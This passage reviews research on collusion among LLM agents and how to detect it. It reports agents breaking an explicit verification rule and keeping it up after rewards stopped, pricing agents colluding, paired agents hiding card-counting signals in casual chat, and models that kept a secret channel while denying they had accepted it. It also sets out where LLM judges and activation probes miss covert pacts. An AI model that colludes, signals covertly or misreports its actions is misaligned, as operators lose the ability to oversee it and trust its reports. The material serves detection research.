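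Shi, Zhang and Yang found collusion in 94% of their trajectories across ten models, where a trajectory is a pair's full series of episodes. To test whether collusion lasts, Cahyono took 15 pairs from each of three models and saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted for the second time. He then continued each pair from its saved history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

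| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continued, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

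Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion. Most pairs kept colluding without it, even after being told that the reward had ended and the verification rule had not changed.

When a new agent replaced one of the pair and the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, so no episode was collusive. But the remaining agent still accepted 73% of the newcomer's work with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon began to accept too. In 13 of 15 Gemini runs, both agents accepted at least two more times within five episodes, compared with 4 of 15 runs when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

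### Is this a pact?

All these agents broke an explicit instruction, but most of them probably did not make a deal. The agents explicitly agreed to one before their first joint acceptance in only 9 of the 45 histories. In one of those 9, a Gemini agent proposed that they accept each other's work if the conclusions seemed reasonable. In the other 36, one agent relaxed the rule privately. Each agent could also gain by ignoring the rule without a deal, because the reward depends on whether a verdict is accurate, not on whether the partner approves in return.

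The replacement experiment supports this reading. Agents trading favours would have reason to stop when a new partner kept rejecting their work, but the remaining agents still accepted most of the work they reviewed. They had apparently learned that a summary was good enough and applied that lesson to any partner. Most of these pairs are better described as two agents breaking the same rule than as a forbidden pact.

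The rule was also unreasonable, since nobody could approve correct work without breaking it. Cahyono accepts that taking a summary was a sensible adaptation at first and considers its persistence the real problem. An agent might still see its earlier rewards as proof that the operator wanted the rule waived. One Gemini agent recalled in its private reasoning that strict adherence had "led to failure" and that a pragmatic approach had earned rewards.

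The problem ended once the agents could follow the rule. Cahyono planted faulty work after the agents learned that complete logs could now be sent, and the formerly collusive agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. This shows that they would read the evidence and catch errors once they could, but it does not test whether they would insist on a complete log when the work was correct.

Cahyono also tried a pricing duopoly and a double auction but abandoned both. New agents did not tend to compete in these games, so he could not tell whether collusion had survived an intervention or the agents were just repeating their earlier moves.

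### Warnings, penalties and new competitors compared

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three interventions in one pricing game between two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. In the table, an index of 0 means the competitive price and 1 means the price a monopolist would charge.

| Intervention | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
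| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty for overcharging | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty reduced a seller's payoff by φX, where X is its accumulated overcharge and φ is the chance of detection, which rose with market prices. The third seller set random prices near the original competitive level of $1.47. Adding this seller lowered the competitive price to $1.38, which the last row uses as its benchmark.

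Garra concludes that changing incentives or market participation works better than a warning. The order of the results supports this, but the gap between the warning and the penalty is uncertain because each row has seven runs and no statistical test compares the interventions. The wording of the agents' prompt mattered even more than the warning. The agents in the table were prompted not to "undermine profitability". With a different prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 without any intervention.

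Penalties reduced collusion less in Cahyono's game. An unexplained 10-point deduction for every acceptance without a complete log left collusion at 66% for GPT-6-Luna and near 100% for DeepSeek and Gemini. When an audit message also named the violation, collusion fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

One reason may be that the deduction was too small. Suppose it is added to the normal reward and an inaccurate verdict earns nothing. If the partner's work is correct with probability q, accepting earns 10q − 10 points on average after the deduction and rejecting earns 10(1 − q), so rejecting is better by 20(1 − q). When work is correct 95% of the time, that advantage is only one point, which an agent could easily fail to notice in the test's four episodes. A 30-point deduction would have been a much stronger test.

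Adding a competitor does not always lower prices either. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long-term goals priced 22% above the competitive level. A third such agent raised the figure to 36%, but a fourth lowered it to 11% and a fifth to 3%. Garra's third seller could not join in collusion because it chose its prices at random, whereas a third LLM agent could. With only two sellers, restricting what one knew about its rival's past prices cut the figure from 22% to 7%.

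These interventions also measure different things. Garra's agents did not know the penalty formula, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They lowered their prices because high prices had become less profitable, so the result does not show whether they would obey a rule against collusion.

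## Detecting and scoring a pact from moves, messages and model internals

High prices, matching votes and skipped challenges are indirect signs of a pact, and each is useful in only one kind of game. More general methods use a record of play to score groups of players for collusion. Some use only the moves, while others use the messages, the model's internals, or the agent's own account of what it did.

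### Moves: a table of who helps whom

The oldest of these methods comes from poker research and predates LLM agents. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a detector that does not depend on a list of known tricks, since colluders can invent new ones. Its "collusion table" assumes only that colluders play to benefit themselves at the other players' expense.

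The method needs a value function, Vⱼ, which estimates the score that player j can expect from any position. A program can produce one by having a standard strategy play out the rest of the game for every seat. Each move by player k may change what player j can expect, and one cell of the table adds up those changes over all of k's moves:

C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(after k's move) − Vⱼ(before k's move)]

In a zero-sum game, where players can gain only what others lose, k's effects on all the players (including k) add up to zero.

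As an invented example, suppose Red, Blue, Green and Yellow play many games of So Long Sucker. The score is a player's chance of winning, and the cells give average effects in percentage points.

| Effect on | Red's moves | Blue's moves | Green's moves | Yellow's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | +6 | −2 | −1 |
| Blue | +5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Green | −4 | −3 | +4 | −2 |
| Yellow | −2 | −3 | −1 | +5 |

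Blue's moves raise Red's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, leave Blue's own chance unchanged, and lower Green's and Yellow's by 3 points each. If everyone starts at 25% and luck has no net effect, adding the changes in each row to that starting chance gives Red 29%, Blue 27%, Green 20% and Yellow 24%.

Mazrooei's team derived two scores from such a table. Total impact adds the four cells that show how the two players in a pair affect themselves and each other, which for Red and Blue gives 1 + 6 + 5 + 0 = 12. Marginal impact takes each player's effect on its partner, subtracts its average effect on everyone else, and adds the two results. Red's moves are worth +5 to Blue and an average of −3 to the others, a difference of 8. Blue's are worth +6 to Red and an average of −3 to the others, a difference of 9, so the pair scores 17.

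| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Red and Blue | 12 | 17 |
| Green and Yellow | 6 | 0 |
| Red and Yellow | 3 | −1.5 |
| Blue and Green | 0 | −4 |
| Blue and Yellow | 0 | −5 |
| Red and Green | −1 | −6.5 |

Both scores rank Red and Blue first. Total impact ranks Green and Yellow second, even though each harms the other, because both play well for themselves. Marginal impact avoids this mistake. It can also detect one-sided favours, such as France playing for England in the earlier Diplomacy example, because half of the score depends only on how France treats England.

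Neither score depends on whether the players were allowed to cooperate. The rules would allow Red and Blue to make their deal at the table but not in another room, and the same moves would score 12 and 17 either way.

Mazrooei and colleagues draw a related distinction between cheating and collusion. They use "cheating" for actions or information outside the structure of the game, such as poker players telling each other their cards, and "collusion" for strategies made up of legal moves, such as always raising after a partner raises. They designed the table for collusion but expect that it could also work for cheating, in which case its scores would not separate the two.

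They knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs and had every possible trio play a million hands of a shortened form of Texas Hold'em. The colluding programs valued each chip their partner won at 90% of a chip of their own. Profits alone would have been a poor guide to who was colluding. The strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, slightly more than the 32 won by a strong honest program. The weak colluders lost about 12, which was less than the 15 lost by a weak honest program but hardly suspicious.

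Some of the other programs were "accidental colluders", which always played as if they were colluding with the neighbour on one side. They represent bad players whose mistakes happen to help somebody. Mazrooei and colleagues report that their scores can identify the real colluders, but they recommend the method only for helping human investigators decide which pairs to examine first.

Applying it to LLM agents would be harder. A million hands is far more play than any of the language-model experiments recorded. Diplomacy also lacks a standard strategy for estimating values, and its players reveal their orders simultaneously. If Austria supports an Italian attack that would otherwise fail, neither order achieves anything alone, so the program credits whichever order it counts second, and would miss Austria's help if it counted Italy's attack second.

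### A shared objective: regret and coalition advantage

Scoring is easier when all the agents are supposed to be on the same side. In Colosseum, an auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, agents divide up software tickets, arrange hospital transfers or schedule meetings. They talk for several rounds, and then each makes its choices. A formula written in advance turns their choices into a total reward, F, that the group is supposed to maximise.

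Let x* be the set of choices with the highest total. A coalition is collusive by at least Δ if its choices, xₛ, combined with baseline choices for everyone else, x₀, fall short of that total by Δ or more:

F(x*) − F(xₛ, x₀) ≥ Δ

This shortfall is the group's regret. It does not show who benefited, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent, which is how much more reward that agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is then

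(average regret of the outsiders) − (average regret of the coalition)

Suppose four agents, A to D, choose among tickets worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. An agent earns a ticket's points only if nobody else takes it, so the best total is 20. A and B secretly agree to take the 8-point and 6-point tickets and persuade C that no work is left. D takes the 2-point ticket. The total is 16, a shortfall of 4. C could have earned 4 more points by taking the 4-point ticket, and D could have earned 2 more by switching to it, so the outsiders' average regret is 3. A and B have no regret, and the coalition advantage is 3.

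Suppose that A and B make the same agreement but do not mislead anyone. C takes the 4-point ticket and D takes the last. The total is 20, and no agent could have done better by changing its own choice, so both measures are zero despite the side deal. In practice, agents are usually suited to different tasks, so taking the best tasks would often lower the total. Even so, coalition advantage mainly detects bad choices by outsiders, so it can miss a pact that leaves them with no good options.

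These tasks are easier to score than a competitive game mainly because their objective is known. With few enough choices, a program can find the best total by trying every combination. It can also work out, without rerunning the agents, what would have happened if one of them had chosen differently. The agents act only once, so no later events obscure the effect of that choice. In a zero-sum game, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so the group's regret is zero whatever anyone does. An investigator would have to measure the victims' losses instead, which again requires finding a fair baseline for the outcome definition.

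Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test nineteen models in two conditions. In the first, two agents had ordinary instructions and a secret channel. The second condition added an instruction to maximise their joint reward. An LLM judge scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many models scored higher with a secret channel than without one.

| Measure | Secret channel only | Channel and instruction |
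|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage increased | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

They conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even without an instruction to do so. The evidence for this is weak, because if the channel made no difference, each model would still have about an even chance of a small increase, and 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time. The effect of the instruction is much clearer, since 15 or more would show an increase by chance only about 1% of the time.

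An example message from an agent that was not given the instruction also looks harmless. The agent claims a task that suits it, suggests that its partner take another and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates". The partner could reasonably see this as doing the job well.

### Agreeing to a pact without carrying it out

Coalition advantage often didn't match the judge's score, and across the nineteen models the correlation between them was slightly negative in both conditions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of collusion. Direct collusion appears in both words and actions, hidden collusion appears only in actions, and attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", appears only in words.

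Agents may fail to act on a pact because they have second thoughts, but the experiments also suggest more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of power. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled the shared resources, while others contained only departments. Coalitions were instructed to benefit themselves without lowering the group's total. Those with the resource agent had low average regret (0.02 to 0.08), while the department-only coalitions, which intended to collude but had little power to do so, had 0.2 to 0.32.

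Colluding can also hurt the colluders. In the ticket task, some tried to influence other agents by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the coalition's own regret because the partners chose the same attractive task. Researchers could mistake such a pair for an honest one if they score only the results, or overestimate the damage if they score only the messages.

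Colosseum also requires the auditor to know which agents belong to the coalition. An investigator who didn't suspect anyone in particular would have to calculate the advantage for every possible pair. There are 6 pairs among four players and 21 among the seven in Diplomacy, so a few would look suspicious by chance.

### Messages: LLM judges at a blackjack table

Judges that track promises in Diplomacy look for commitments that players state openly. Rose and colleagues tested LLM judges on agents that were trying to hide their cooperation. In their card-counting game, four LLM agents play blackjack and chat between hands. In 20 sessions, two players worked together. One tracked how favourable the remaining cards were and signalled this through ordinary-sounding conversation, and the other adjusted its bets accordingly. Each pair invented a new code in private before play, so no single phrase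 gave away every pair. In another 20 sessions, all four players were honest.

| Judge | What it received | Collusive sessions flagged (of 20) | Honest sessions flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of a different kind of collusion | 1 | 0 |
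| Gemma-4 31B | General instruction | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instruction | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |

A detector's hit rate means little without its false alarm rate. Given only a general instruction, Sonnet 5 flagged every session, collusive or honest. Given a description of the threat, it flagged 95% of collusive sessions and 45% of honest ones. At these rates, if one session in a hundred were collusive, about one in 48 of its flags would be correct.

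Sonnet 5 made no mistakes after seeing examples of the same kind of signalling, but it found only 11 of the 20 pairs when its examples came from committee discussions. A strong judge could therefore give good results to an organiser who already knows what to look for. Twenty honest sessions are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A judge that wrongly accuses 14% of honest sessions would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 20.

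The bets provide separate evidence. Bets by the partners who received the signals had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, compared with roughly zero for everyone else. But the correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 across sessions and exceeded 0.5 in only 11 of the 20. Rose and colleagues checked the weaker cases and found that the players were still trying to use their code but doing it badly. Even a high correlation would not prove that anyone had signalled, because the whole table can see the cards that determine the count and a skilled player could follow it alone. Bridge's test is stronger because it relies on choices that match cards the player could not have seen.

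### Model internals: reading a pact from activations

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to push for the worse of two options. They kept the 36 runs in which both agents voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

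The training gives a direction, d, that best separates colluding from honest agents. A new agent's score is its activations, z, projected onto that direction:

s = z · d

One way to combine four agents' scores is to subtract the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two. Scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4 would give 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0. This method assumes the investigator knows there are two colluders. The other four methods include taking the single highest score and measuring how similar the agents' activations are.

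The researchers then applied the probes, without further training, to blackjack and to six kinds of simulated work, such as code review and news reporting. They report AUROC, the probability that a collusive run scores higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Simulated work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
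| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three kinds of work) | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

On blackjack, at least one method was almost perfect for each model, while most of the judges did badly on the same sessions. But similarity of activations was the best method for GPT-OSS and the worst for DeepSeek, and an investigator would have to choose a method before knowing who had colluded. Rose and colleagues point out that statistical theory offers no single best test when the size and identity of the colluding group are unknown.

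A method with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method for Llama found only 38% of the collusive runs in the simulated work. The 1% is approximate, because there were only 36 honest runs and a single false alarm among them would be 2.8%. Collusion in the simulated work was even harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64, which is discouraging for a seven-player game like Diplomacy, though they remained nearly perfect on blackjack.

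The probes may be detecting that an agent was told to collude, whether or not it goes on to do so, because the colluders' instructions were part of the text that produced the activations. Rose and colleagues varied the wording between scenarios and gave all the agents the same final request. They also trained a control probe on two random halves of the honest agents, and it found no difference between them. Neither half had been told to collude, however, so this control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes detect the instructions. The blackjack results fit this explanation, since the probes did just as well on a set that included sessions where the bets did not follow the signals.

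Collusion that arises without instructions is a better test of the probes. Rose and colleagues tried them on the mutual-review game of Shi, Zhang and Yang, where at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 episodes. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. A judge reading the transcripts would not have done well either, because the agents almost never mentioned the collusion.

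Probes also need access to the model's activations. A contest organiser can get these from an open-weight model, but for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer would have to do the monitoring.

### Self-report: asking the agent

An investigator could ask an agent whether it joined a pact. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this with four newer models that had accepted a secret tool in Liar's Bar under the neutral wording. They continued each of 114 recorded acceptances in four ways, for 456 continuations in total. The four versions varied whether an observer could check the record or see only the agent's public report, and whether a proven acceptance carried a 10-point penalty or no consequence. Each agent chose whether to keep or disable the tool, then answered whether it had accepted the tool earlier.

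Agents denied accepting a tool 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they kept it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, kept its secret channel and reported, "I did not accept the offered tool." The table below converts the published percentages to counts, with results for fair tools (open to every player) in the last column.

| Model | Secret tool, report only | Secret tool, record available | Fair tool, report only |
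|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 13 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

Of the 72 denials, 70 came when the observer could not check the record. The penalty had no consistent effect. When it applied, denials about the channel rose from 2 to 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 7 to 2 for GPT-5.5.

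Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting the fair tools as well as the secret ones, so its denials are not specific to collusion. It had also refused the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see its decision. It may avoid admitting to any tool when asked. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the two OpenAI models conceal selectively, because both models denied accepting secret tools but never fair ones. The evidence is reasonable for GPT-5.5 but weak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol denied 15% of its acceptances regardless of the tool, it would still have about a 38% chance of making no denials in six reports about fair tools.

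A denial is also not necessarily a breach, because Liar's Bar rewards bluffing and an agent could treat a public report as another chance to mislead its opponents. The agents had no instruction to answer truthfully in spite of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz do not treat the denials as proof of hidden intent, and they recommend checking system records instead of relying on what agents report. Such checks are easy when accepting a tool leaves a record, but much harder when two agents reach an understanding through messages that the game allows.

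### Three questions for every kind of evidence

An investigator needs to establish whether the players had an agreement, whether they acted on it, and whether it broke a rule. Moves, messages and model internals differ in how much they help answer each question.

| Evidence | Was there an agreement? | Was it acted on? | Did it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion table | No. Bad play can look the same | Partly. It shows who helped whom | No |
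| Regret and coalition advantage | No | Partly, if the best outcome is known | No |
| Messages and LLM judges | Yes, if the agreement is in plain words | No | No |
| Probes on activations | Perhaps. They may detect instructions to collude | No | No |
| Self-report | An admission helps, but a denial proves little | Little | No |
| Harness log | Yes, for recorded offers and acceptances | Yes, when compared with the moves | No |
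| Text of the rule | No | No | Yes, once the facts are known |

An LLM judge can answer the last question only if its prompt includes the rule, and the answer then comes from the rule, not the transcript. The rule also determines which of the other columns matter, since it may ban agreements, moves or both.

In experiments by Rose and colleagues, probes were better at detecting a pact that broke no stated rule than one that did. They worked best on blackjack, where the operator had told two players to signal to each other. The players' prompts warned them not to get caught but contained no rule against signalling. The probes did much worse on the mutual-review game, where the agents broke a written rule.
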